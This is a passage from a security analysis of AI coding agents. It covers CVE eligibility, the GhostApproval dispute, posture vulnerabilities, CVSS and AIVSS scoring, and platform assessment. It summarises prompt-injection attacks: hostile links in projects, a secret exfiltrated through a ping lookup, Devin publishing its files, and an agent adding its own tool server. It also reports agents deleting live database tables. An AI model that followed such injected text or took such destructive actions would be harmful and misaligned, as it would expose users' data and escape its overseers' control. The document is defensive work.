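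Vendors also often decide first, because many organisations that assign CVEs are vendors covering their own products. If a vendor acknowledges a vulnerability, other assigning organisations should normally agree, but the rules don't ask them to accept a denial in the same way. When a vendor refuses to assign a CVE for a publicly disclosed problem, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. Assigning organisations that can't clearly decide should lean towards issuing a CVE.

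### Why feature abuse fits poorly

Some feature abuse fits the CVE rules well. Under the rules, insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities, especially if they cause surprising behaviour or let an attacker exploit the product directly. Each product that uses another product's function unsafely should also get its own CVE, if a safe way to use the function exists. This rule fits the coding agents that ran Git on untrusted projects without overriding its dangerous settings, and it puts responsibility on the agents' developers.

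Other cases are harder to record:

- **Choices by the user.** A well-documented change from the default, made by an authorised user, should not count as a vulnerability. Turning off approval prompts on a computer that can reach a live database is dangerous, but the vendor may have nothing to patch.
- **Combinations.** Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate CVEs. The route from OpenClaw's model output to control of the computer therefore has records for its parts but no CVE for the whole path.
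- **Imperfect filters.** Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method does not normally count. An attacker who rewords a prompt injection until a filter misses it has probably not found a vulnerability under this rule. A filter that fails to check one type of document might still qualify, because the rule makes an exception for specific flaws in how a developer built the filter.
- **Malicious extensions.** General-purpose malicious code can't receive a CVE, which would seem to exclude the fake finance skill's malware. A legitimate product that an attacker has altered may receive one.

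A CVE record must also name at least one affected product. A company's own setup of agents, passwords and servers isn't a product others can install, so a public record of a flaw in it would help few other people.

Weakness classes may not cover a group of settings that are dangerous only in combination. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, for example, describes a single insecure default that the vendor expects an installer or administrator to change.

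A vulnerability's class can also be a poor guide to its fix. In 2025, Anthropic fixed an unclear trust warning in Claude Code by rewriting it. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) lists the problem as code injection, which describes what an attacker could achieve but hardly suggests that the fix was clearer wording.

### The argument from user responsibility

Wiz reported GhostApproval to Anthropic on February 14, 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that the attack fell outside Claude Code's threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz interprets the reply as making the user responsible for the result. Anthropic's documentation similarly makes users responsible for "reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval".

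The best argument for this position is that no tool can verify that every project a user opens is safe. A script that deletes a thousand files could be a clean-up tool or sabotage, and the platform may have no way of detecting which its author intended. If Anthropic accepted responsibility for every malicious project, it would have to block a lot of legitimate work or ask users to approve nearly everything, and they would soon stop reading the prompts. Developers take the same risk when they download a project and run its tests without an agent, and few would blame the program that opened the folder.

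Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to other reports. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes how Claude Code ran a project's configuration after the user switched to another branch, a parallel version of the project. Anthropic replied that trusting a folder also covers content later checked out into it, as in Visual Studio Code. It also declined the TrustFall report. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Anthropic treats accepting the trust dialog as consent to the project's full configuration.

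A clear boundary at least lets companies know which risks they must handle. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes central settings that companies can use to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers, and that developers can't override on their own machines. But Adversa AI told the publication that it had seldom seen companies configure these settings securely.

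The argument is weaker when no user is present. Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, for example in an automated build job. Adversa AI made a version of TrustFall for such jobs that needs no click. Someone chose to use the agent in the job, but may have done so long before an attacker changed the project.

### Consent to what the prompt showed

Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information. It calls the user's consent "formally present but substantively empty" because someone who approved an edit to a project settings file did not knowingly approve a change to the file that controls who can log in to their computer.

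This objection doesn't require the platform to vouch for the project. Claude Code could have displayed the real destination by looking up the link on the user's own disk, whatever the author's intentions. Similarly, a bank can't guarantee that the people its customers pay are honest, but if its confirmation screen shows one account and the money goes to another, the customer has not approved the payment.

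The user trusted the folder, but the write went outside it. Anthropic promises in its current documentation that, in manual mode, Claude Code can't modify files in parent folders without explicit permission. Approving a prompt that names only a file inside the project is hard to describe as explicit permission to change one elsewhere. By that standard, GhostApproval exploited a defect in Claude Code and was not pure feature abuse.

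Anthropic's handling of other reports shows where it has drawn the line:

| Problem in Claude Code | What the user had decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A hook ran after an unclear trust warning | To trust the folder | Advisory and a clearer warning |
| A project's tool server started before the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536) | Nothing yet | CVE and fix |
| A project's settings made Claude Code skip the trust dialog (CVE-2026-33068) | Nothing | CVE and fix |
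| A link led to a file the user had blocked (CVE-2026-25724) | To deny access | CVE and fix |
| A link let a sandboxed command cause a write outside the project (CVE-2026-39861) | Nothing about that write | CVE and fix |
| Settings from another branch ran | To trust the folder earlier | Declined |
| TrustFall | To trust the folder | Declined |
| GhostApproval | To trust the folder and approve an edit under the link's name | Declined |

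GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* all describe Claude Code acting before the user had made a decision, without the user's decision, or against it. Anthropic declined the three reports in which the user had agreed to something.

The unclear trust warning is an exception, and it weakens Anthropic's reply to Wiz. The user had accepted that warning too, yet Anthropic rewrote it because it was unclear. GitLab rates the problem's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The old warning was unclear in every project, whereas the GhostApproval prompt was misleading only if a project contained a hostile link. That is a weak reason to treat the cases differently, because users most need an accurate prompt when a project is hostile.

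Forkast mistakenly reported that GhostApproval in Claude Code received CVE-2026-39861. That number belongs to the sandbox flaw in the table, which Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* credits to a different researcher. Wiz's GhostApproval disclosure lists no CVE for Claude Code.

### When the warning shipped

Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about the state of the product when Wiz made its report. The public record gives these dates:

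| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic releases version 2.1.32, which it later says included a warning about links |
| February 13 | Anthropic releases version 2.1.42, which Wiz lists as affected |
| February 14 | Wiz reports the problem |
| February 15 | Anthropic replies that it is outside the threat model |
| February 19 | Anthropic releases version 2.1.49, with more informative prompts for some file restrictions |
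| July 7 | Anthropic tells Wiz about the February 5 warning |
| July 8 | Wiz publishes its findings |

Wiz published a screenshot of a prompt from version 2.1.42 that lacks the warning. If the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 and worked in every case, that prompt should have displayed it. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning came from an internal review, so by Anthropic's account Wiz's work did not prompt the change.

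No public source resolves this. Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.1.32 doesn't mention a warning about links, but such lists often leave out small changes. The entry for version 2.1.49 describes path safety prompts that now give the reason for a restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context". Perhaps both accounts are true, and Claude Code already detected some links but didn't explain the danger to the user. This is a guess, because the entry doesn't mention links, but someone could test it by running Wiz's demonstration on the February versions.

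The date matters for judging how Anthropic handled the report, but it doesn't settle whether a misleading prompt is a vulnerability. Vendors can add protections beyond what their threat models require, so the warning isn't an admission that the prompt is a vulnerability.

Anthropic's documentation now describes stricter behaviour. If Claude Code tries to edit a path that is itself a link, its file tools refuse and direct the model to the real file. If a folder further up the path is a link that leads outside the project, the edit is no longer approved automatically, and any prompt shows the real destination. Before opening an approved file, Claude Code also checks that the path still leads to the same place. An optional setting, available since October 30 according to Anthropic's later changelog, makes the file tools refuse every write outside the working folders. The platform could therefore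 address the attack without judging whether a project was trustworthy.

### A fault in the combination

Salomon and colleagues argue that the fault can lie in how a company has combined its agents, settings and access, even when there is no misleading prompt to correct and no user made an obviously unreasonable choice. They base this partly on the case of a team whose agents deleted tables from live databases.

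The agents had used DROP TABLE, a database command that deletes a table and everything in it. A review found that the deletions matched the work the developers had requested, so the company didn't treat them as security incidents.

Salomon and colleagues still see a vulnerability in the arrangement that allowed the deletions. They call it an agentic posture vulnerability (APV), where "posture" means the lasting arrangement of an agent's settings, access and controls. An APV must meet all four conditions:

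| Condition | In the database case |
|---|---|
| The arrangement lasts beyond a single event | Approval prompts stayed off, and the credentials stayed within reach |
| It applies to at least one kind of task that the company approves or expects | The agents were doing ordinary debugging |
| The agent can cause a consequential effect | It could delete tables from live databases |
| The effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to govern the agent's authority | No separate check came before a deletion |

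The mandate is what the available evidence shows the agent was authorised to do. This evidence can include the user's instructions, work tickets and company policy. If the mandate is unclear, Salomon and colleagues want someone to review the case rather than assume a violation.

The third condition concerns the agent's effective authority, which is everything it can cause with its combined tools, credentials and network access, within the limits that are actually enforced. If the database reliably rejects deletions from the agent's account, deletion isn't part of that authority, even if the agent has a tool that can send the command.

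An APV isn't a new kind of mistake. OWASP's category of excessive agency already covers the underlying problem. Salomon and colleagues propose a way to record one instance of the problem in one company and keep track of it until someone deals with it. They identify six patterns, which can overlap:

| Pattern | Problem | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | The agent can take serious actions without approval | Restrict those actions or require approval |
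| Unreviewed installed capability | A plugin, skill, hook or MCP server adds authority that nobody reviewed | Allow only reviewed extensions |
| Over-broad connector authority | A connection to a service allows changes the task doesn't need | Remove the unnecessary write access |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can use credentials that are too broad or last too long | Issue short-lived credentials for each task |
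| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can cause serious effects by routes that leave too little evidence | Block those routes or monitor them |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | Ordinary development work can reach live or sensitive systems | Separate the accounts and make live access read-only by default |

The database case combines the first and last patterns. Poor logging fits the fifth pattern only if the missing evidence makes a consequential action hard to investigate or control.

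### Opening and closing a record

If the company had looked for this problem before its agents deleted anything, it could have opened a record as soon as it confirmed that approvals were off and the agents could reach live databases. Waiting for a deletion would have left the danger in place with no one responsible for it.

Salomon and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Discover the arrangement and confirm that the agent can cause the effect.
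2. List the affected agents, accounts, credentials and systems, and assign an owner.
3. Decide whether to repair the problem, reduce it or accept the risk for a limited time.
4. Change the agent's authority or the controls on it.
5. Test every affected setup again.

The record should also include when the exposure began, what the agents were authorised to do, and any related alerts. In the database case, the exposure began when an agent first had live database access with approvals disabled. To close the record, the team would have to test all three developers' agents and confirm that the database either blocked deletions or required separate authorisation for them.

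An alert for DROP TABLE would not be enough, because the agent might damage a table in another way during its next task, and the alert may arrive only after the data is gone. Salomon and colleagues therefore want proof that the effect is no longer possible, not just that one command has stopped appearing in the logs.

Salomon and colleagues' rules for closing a record are too generous in one respect. A team can close a record by showing that the effect is "narrower", but an agent that can delete 99 live tables instead of 100 has narrower authority and is still dangerous. The record should state in advance how much reduction is enough. A team can also close a record by formally accepting the risk, which doesn't change what the agent can do. The rules require a named owner and a review date for this. The review matters because the same agent may later get more access or different work.

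### Whether the definition is too broad

Most coding agents with ordinary command-line access meet the first three conditions. Their settings persist, their owners expect them to write code, and they can delete or disclose something important. For these agents, whether an abused feature counts as a vulnerability depends on the fourth condition.

On a literal reading, many would meet that one too. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake may be able to delete the user's photos, even though it has no mandate to do so. If every such ability counted as an APV, a company with 500 developers could have hundreds of records on the first day and little idea which to address first.

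The definition also doesn't specify who decides that a check is a "required check". A careful company that requires approval for every database change could therefore have more APVs than a careless one that requires none. Even the database case is uncertain on this point, because Salomon and colleagues describe no independent check before the deletions but cite no company rule that required one.

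It is also unclear when a check is sufficient. If ordinary approval prompts are sufficient, turning them back on might close the database record. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a prompt would be weak protection for an irreplaceable table.

The definition excludes some cases. An agent on a disposable machine with no secrets and no network access would normally fail the third condition, even with all its prompts turned off. An agent that can only read a public calendar would fail it too.

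Before looking for APVs, a company could make the definition more useful by listing the effects it cares about, such as deleting live data, sending customer records outside the company and making payments. It could then specify what check each effect needs and who can authorise an exception. Two reviewers would be more likely to reach the same answer, though they would still need some judgement.

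Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement and needs testing. Their paper is a vendor's position paper, with one anonymised case and no data on how common APVs are. It proposes tests, such as comparing teams that keep these records with teams that respond only to alerts. If the records help, problems should get an owner and stay fixed more often, and should last for less time. Until someone runs such a comparison, a company that already tracks excessive permissions well has little reason to replace its system, though it could add the questions about tasks and combined access.

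### Five hard cases

A product defect and a weak security posture can exist together, and the absence of a CVE doesn't rule out either. The "documented unsafe option" below is Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode, which skips permission prompts. Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

| Case | Product defect? | CVE? | Posture problem? | Who can repair it? |
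|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro's agent added its own tool server | Yes, the agent could change settings that controlled it | None for this attack, though a related flaw has one | Possibly, if the computer also gave Kiro access it didn't need | AWS, which has fixed it |
| GhostApproval | Yes, though Anthropic disputes this for Claude Code | Yes for Amazon Q and Cursor, pending for Google at disclosure, none listed for the others | Possibly, if the agent could write to sensitive files without needing to | Each vendor, while users can limit the damage with a sandbox |
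| Azure DevOps review agent | Arguably, because the server didn't mark pull request descriptions as outside text | None by July 22, 2026 | Yes, if a review of one project can reach others | Microsoft can improve the server, and the customer can narrow its access |
| Documented unsafe option | No, if it works as described | No, if an authorised user chooses it | Yes on a machine with important access, normally no on an isolated one | The user or employer |
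| Database deletions | None known | None | Yes, if the company requires a check before such deletions | The company's database, account and platform teams |

Whether an unsafe setting counts as a vulnerability can depend on who chose it. A developer who turns on bypassPermissions on an isolated test machine is using a documented feature. CVE-2026-33068 covers a flaw that let a downloaded project select the same mode and so suppress the trust dialog. The CVE rules exclude documented changes by an authorised user, but that exclusion doesn't cover a stranger who writes a project's settings file.

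Both repairs are needed in the Azure DevOps case. Marking the descriptions as outside text would only make an attack less likely to work, and a customer who limits the agent to one project doesn't protect other customers.

Vendors could also use the idea of a posture problem as an excuse to leave customers to deal with product defects. Salomon and colleagues guard against this by insisting that product flaws still receive CVEs and patches. For example, only the vendor can fix an approval prompt that doesn't show where the agent will write, although customers can keep important files out of the agent's reach.

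## Scoring severity when the agent adds to the harm

Most companies find more security problems than they can fix at once, and many start with the CVSS score, the 0 to 10 severity rating quoted above for several flaws in OpenClaw, when deciding which to fix first. A flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts alone than in a program that waits for instructions, and people disagree about how well CVSS reflects this.

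### What CVSS measures

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, published the current scoring rules in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). The base score depends on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm follows.

The assessor rates disclosure of data, unauthorised changes and loss of service as none, low or high. They do this once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and again for subsequent systems, which cover anything else that is harmed, including people's safety. Suppose a flaw in a hospital's scheduling agent lets an attacker read the agent's messages and cancel operations in a separate booking system. The disclosed messages count as harm to the vulnerable system, and the cancelled operations as harm to a subsequent system.

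Threat metrics then adjust the score for whether attackers are using the flaw. Environmental metrics adjust it for local conditions, such as a company's own protections and how important the affected system is to it. The organisation using the product has to supply both. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone to assess risk.

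### Whether CVSS understates the danger

*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risks, criticises CVSS for having no way to include risk factors specific to AI. For example, no base metric covers an agent's memory or its autonomy (what it can do without a new human decision).

The published evidence that this makes scores too low is weak. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average base scores of only 1.84 for agent skills that exposed data and 2.30 for those with supply-chain problems. A language model acting as judge called such skills suspicious, but its judgement doesn't measure harm. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated one set of threats with both CVSS 3.1 and an older OWASP method. The OWASP method usually gave the higher rating and labelled six threats critical, while CVSS labelled none critical. The comparison doesn't show which method is right.

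A better argument is that CVSS may lower the base score far too much when an attack needs the user to accept an approval prompt. The score is lower because the attacker then depends on someone else's decision, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that users often accept dangerous prompts.

Defenders of CVSS can reply that it already covers much of the harm an agent adds. If an attacker could use a flawed agent to change a company's payroll, the assessor can record high harm to a subsequent system. FIRST also tells assessors to assume the reasonable worst case across different deployments. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, they should score the product as if it were in that configuration. So a flaw that can be exploited only when approvals are off shouldn't get a lower base score just because most users leave them on.

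How much of this is included in the published score depends on the assessor. For example, two OpenClaw adapters had the same naming mistake, but their advisories had quite different scores. The line between the vulnerable system and subsequent systems can also be unclear. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum discussion among XWiki developers, one participant notes that the project's security policy gives no guidance on where to draw it. With an agent, an assessor might reasonably count the user's mailbox as part of either.

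CVSS can express much of the danger an agent adds, but a company that reads only the published score may miss it. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, provides only base metrics, so each company has to work out the threat and environmental metrics itself.

### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8, apparently the latest release, to March 19.

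The calculation has two steps:

- **Uplift** = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- **Score** = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten ratings, each of which must be 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP defines them roughly as follows:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
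| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can make changes, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Natural language | Accepts only structured input | Used for questions, not actions | Drives planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Acts on broad information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same behaviour | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely |
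| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between accounts | Takes on roles as it runs |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

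The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection, with a default of 1.00. Protection counts as strong only if it is tested and consistently enforced.

The bands are the same as in CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The base score must come from CVSS 4.0. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that vulnerability databases haven't fully adopted that version, so an assessor may have to calculate the base score first.

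### A worked example

Suppose a property company uses the same flawed document reader in two agents. The flaw has a base score of 5.0, and researchers have published a demonstration, so the threat multiplier is 0.97.

One agent answers staff questions about building manuals. It scores 0.5 on natural language, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, and 0 on every other factor, for a factor sum of 2. The other reads tenants' messages, orders repairs without approval, remembers earlier cases and works with a supplier's agent. Its factor sum is 6.

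| Agent | Uplift | Mitigation factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | 5 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.97 | 1.00 | 6.0 (Medium) |
| Orders repairs | 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91 | 1.00 | 7.9 (High) |
| Orders repairs, with strong protection | 2.91 | 0.67 | 5.3 (Medium) |

This is sensible, though limited. The repair agent can do more with the attacker's text, so the company should deal with that agent first. OWASP also usefully advises that when most of the score comes from the agent, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

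### Where the formula breaks down

The ten factors have equal weight. With a base score of 5.0, raising any factor from 0 to 1 adds about half a point, so freedom to act alone in a live system counts the same as poor logging. OWASP lists different factors as most important for different risks, but the formula doesn't use that list.

Adding the factors also misses how they interact. An agent with powerful tools is much more dangerous if it can use them without approval, but autonomy adds little risk if the agent has no tools. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant rates 0 for tools and the flaw's base score is only 2.1, but the other factors add up to 6.5, which raises the final score to 7.1 (High).

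OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because its goals shift during the conversation, but the definition of a 1 requires an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. A 0.5 seems closer to the definition, and it would lower the score to 6.7 and the severity rating to Medium.

The factors have too little effect when the base is high and too much when it is low. A base of 9.4 leaves only 0.6 points for uplift, so the flaw is Critical whether the agent is a simple search tool or runs a factory. A flaw with a base of 0 causes no harm, yet with a factor sum of 8 and the default multipliers it would score 7.8 (High).

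The uplift may also count something the base score already includes. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises both the base score's rating for harm to subsequent systems and the uplift's ratings for tools and multiple agents. By contrast, in an example where an agent shuts off a city's water supply, OWASP records no harm to subsequent systems, although FIRST includes human safety in that category. Recording that harm would have raised the base score, so part of the uplift makes up for a base score that was too low.

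The mitigation factor is coarse but has a large effect on the score. Strong protection limits every score to 6.7, so no flaw with that protection can rate High, even if attackers are exploiting it and the agent controls a power station. A team that needs a score below 7.0 to release its agent therefore has an incentive to call its protections strong. The factor can also reduce a score too little. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 can't score below 6.3, even on a disposable machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

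OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and says it came from agreement among the designers, not from measurements. It argues that a floor is needed because no protection can fully anticipate an agent's behaviour. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the largest reduction should be a third.

The threat multiplier adds little to the score of a flaw that attackers are already using. For the repair agent, real attacks would raise the score from 7.9 to 8.0. OWASP reasons that an attack written in ordinary language takes little work to reuse, so a demonstration is nearly as dangerous as an attack. Even so, a company that has time to fix only one flaw today should normally choose one under attack over one that has only been demonstrated.

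The formula is hardest to apply when no component has a defect. The team whose agents deleted live database tables had a posture vulnerability, a dangerous combination of settings and access, but there was no flaw for CVSS to score. With a base score of 0, the formula would give the same result for any agent with the same ten ratings, whether the tables held test data or the only copy of customers' records.

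### Whether anyone has tested the scores

OWASP reports no study comparing AIVSS scores with the harm that flaws later caused. It also reports no test of whether different assessors reach the same score, which matters because a half-point difference on one factor can change the severity band.

It does report a December 2025 survey in which contributors to the project ranked ten kinds of agent risk. It calls this an "external validation signal", though project contributors are hardly external. Their ranking also differs from the example scores. They put manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but the example of it has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but the example of that risk scores 9.4. Each example covers only one scenario, so the ranking and the scores could both be right, but the survey does little to support the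 formula.

The examples also suggest that AIVSS may not separate urgent problems from less urgent ones very well. By CVSS base score, three of the ten are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP chose serious scenarios and assumed no mitigation, so the scores of ordinary findings would probably be more spread out.

The formula has changed a lot between drafts. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the base score with the factor sum. One threat with a base score of 8.9 scored 6.3 overall, so accounting for the agent made it look less severe. A factor sum of 4 reproduces that result, and the same inputs give 9.3 in version 0.8. The newer formula is better because an agent's abilities can no longer reduce the score, but the threat's move from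 Medium to Critical shows how much the score depends on the designers' choices.

Real incidents could provide a better test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 451 records that fall within OWASP's list of agent risks, but it uses the list to index incidents, not to measure their severity. Researchers could score the flaws behind such incidents without knowing the outcomes, then check whether higher scores went with greater harm and whether AIVSS predicted that harm better than CVSS alone.

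### When a category works better

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the formula with a decision tree, a short series of questions that leads to an action instead of a score. Vendors and customers can use different trees because they make different decisions. A vendor may need to decide whether to release an emergency patch, and a customer whether to disconnect an agent until the patch arrives.

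OWASP is working on an SSVC approach for agents, intended for use alongside AIVSS. Until that is ready, a company could write its own tree. A simple one might look like this:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agent cause serious harm that the company can't undo? | Next question | Fix on the normal schedule |
| Does a tested control outside the model prevent that harm? | Fix on the normal schedule | Next question |
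| Can outsiders influence the agent, or has it already done something similar? | Remove the access today | Remove the access this week |

The database team can use the decision tree even though there is no defect to score. If the agents could reach tables that the company couldn't restore, the answers would be yes, no and yes, and the company would remove the access that day. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 could wait for the normal patching schedule if it were on a disposable machine with no secrets or network access.

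A category is more useful than a number when only a few responses are possible, when one fact should outweigh the others, or when the inputs are too rough to support a decimal. AIVSS scores are already almost categories. OWASP tells assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, so the ten ratings and two multipliers are mainly used to choose one of four severity bands.

Decision trees also depend on judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as serious harm or a tested control. But a manager who disagrees with the result can see which answer to challenge, whereas a score of 7.9 could come from many different sets of ratings. Numerical scores are more useful to a company with thousands of findings, because a tree may put hundreds of them in the same group. The company could use CVSS scores, adjusted for its own environment, to rank the product flaws within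 each group, but it would have to rank problems that don't involve a product flaw by the harm they could cause.

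## How to assess an agent platform

Someone has to test a control before a decision tree can be used to assess whether it prevents serious harm. Conventional security reviews rarely include such a test. Reviewers look for flaws in the code, compare installed software with lists of known vulnerable versions, and check which services outsiders can reach over the network.

Agent platforms need all of this, since many of the problems described so far were ordinary defects. But each activity misses some kinds of feature abuse.

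| Review activity | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for code flaws | Phone frameworks that paste text into a command line | A working tool that serves a stranger, as in the Azure DevOps attack |
| Check for vulnerable versions | Old copies of Cursor with a published CVE | Kiro's tool-server flaw, which never received a CVE |
| Map network exposure | An OpenClaw gateway open to the internet | Hostile text that arrives through an approved service, such as email |

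### Putting the limits outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that security should hold even if the model requests the worst action available to it. An operating system treats programs this way, limiting what each one can do without judging whether it is malicious. The paper's main reason is that determined attackers have repeatedly got past defences that rely on a model's training or on a second model. A more resistant model still helps, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

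The limits belong at the action boundary, the paper's term for the point where the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or saves lasting information. There, a reference monitor (ordinary software that the model can't bypass) allows or rejects each request according to a written policy. Under the paper's definition, a forbidden action that the monitor blocks is not a security violation, even if hostile text led the model to request it. An assessor should therefore look at what the agent did, not only at how the model responded.

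The paper takes five principles from older security research and marks which of them each of eleven real attacks violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the components that enforce its limits | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
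| Secure information flow | Sensitive information can't reach places that shouldn't have it | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 |

One of the attacks, from 2025, exploited Claude Code's list of commands that needed no approval. Many commands that could send data to unknown places required the user's approval, but ping, which checks whether another computer responds, did not. Ping has to look up the other computer's address, and hostile text could lead the agent to hide a secret in that lookup. The paper classes the attack under least privilege, because the agent didn't need permission to ping arbitrary addresses, and information flow, because the secret reached a stranger's server.

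Another attack was almost entirely feature abuse. The coding agent Devin had a tool that made a program on its machine reachable from the internet, so that people could test the program. A hostile web page got Devin to use this tool to publish all of Devin's files. The paper suggests a setting that limits what the tool can expose and that only someone outside the sandbox can change, but notes that the right limit may depend on the task.

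The counts don't show how often each principle fails in practice. Ten of the eleven attacks come from a single blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed as an affiliation on the paper. All eleven violate information flow partly because the paper stretches that principle to cover an agent that accepts instructions from an unknown source. The table and the text are also inconsistent on two attacks. For example, the attack on ChatGPT's memory is described in the text as a violation of least privilege but isn't marked as one in the table. The principles are more useful as questions to ask about a platform than as a way to classify attacks.

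A monitor also needs a correct policy, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably derive one from a plain-language task. A phone app's developer can declare the permissions the app needs in advance because its purpose is fairly fixed, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If a user says, "Fix the checkout page, but leave customer data alone," the policy has to specify what counts as customer data and whether the agent may read an error log that contains a customer's name.

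Ideally, the policy would allow exactly the actions that the user's words allow. According to the paper, nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous and any program that interprets them may be wrong. Existing systems can strictly enforce a policy that someone supplies, or use a model to write one with no guarantee that it is correct. An assessor therefore needs to test whether the platform enforces the policy and ask someone who knows the work whether the policy is right.

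### The procedure

A company can apply these principles in nine steps:

1. Inventory the harness, along with the agent's credentials and connected services.
2. Work out the agent's effective authority.
3. List who can write to each input the agent trusts.
4. State what each boundary promises.
5. Test each promise with harmless markers.
6. Test combinations across components.
7. Repeat trials that depend on the model.
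8. Retest after each change.
9. Confirm that the harmful effect is unreachable.

Suppose a ferry company has a coding agent that repairs its booking website. Customers report faults through a public form, which creates a ticket. The agent reads the ticket, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which a developer must approve. It can also reply to the customer. Months ago, a developer gave the agent a credential for the live bookings database so it could investigate a fault, and the agent still has it.

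### Finding out what the agent can do

The company should base its inventory on the running system, because documents may omit anything added after they were written. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends recording the version and patch history of every MCP agent and tool, and regularly scanning the network for unapproved servers.

| Item | What it does | Who can write to it |
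|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Give the agent its tasks | Anyone who uses the public form |
| Ticket tool | Reads tickets and posts replies | The company that runs the ticket service |
| Instruction file and hooks | Guide the model and run commands | Developers, after a colleague approves the change |
| Test scripts | Run without approval | Developers and the agent |
| Database credential | Lets its holder read and change live bookings | Operations staff |
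| Sandbox settings | Allow connections to the ticket service, the database and a package registry | Operations staff |

Listing every possible action would take too long, so it is easier to start with the most harmful effects and work backwards to the actions that could cause them. The ferry company starts with the loss of live bookings, the disclosure of passenger records and the release of unreviewed code.

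The agent's effective authority includes deleting bookings, even though none of its tools is labelled "delete bookings". It can edit the test scripts and run them without approval, and the scripts can use the database credential. It can also read passenger records and post them in a reply to a ticket.

The last column of the table shows who could exploit this. A customer writes the ticket and reads the reply, so a stranger can influence what the agent does and see some of the results.

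### Stating and testing the promises

A useful promise is specific enough for a test to disprove. "The sandbox is secure" is too vague, but "commands can connect only to these three services" is testable. The ferry company writes down five:

| Promise | Who made it | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tests run without approval | The platform's vendor | Holds |
| Commands can connect only to the three listed services | The platform's vendor | Holds |
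| No code goes live until a developer approves it | The company, in its repository settings | Holds |
| A reply never contains another customer's data | Nobody | Fails |
| The agent can't change live bookings | Nobody | Fails |

Writing the promises down shows, even before any testing, that the staff had relied on two promises nobody had made. If one of the vendor's promises had failed, the company could have reported a defect. These two failures are posture problems, which the company has to fix itself even though every component works.

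To test safely, the company copies the whole setup and gives the copy a separate database of invented bookings. One booking contains a unique marker, like those TrustProbe used for skills. If the marker turns up in a reply to a ticket, the tester knows the agent disclosed that booking.

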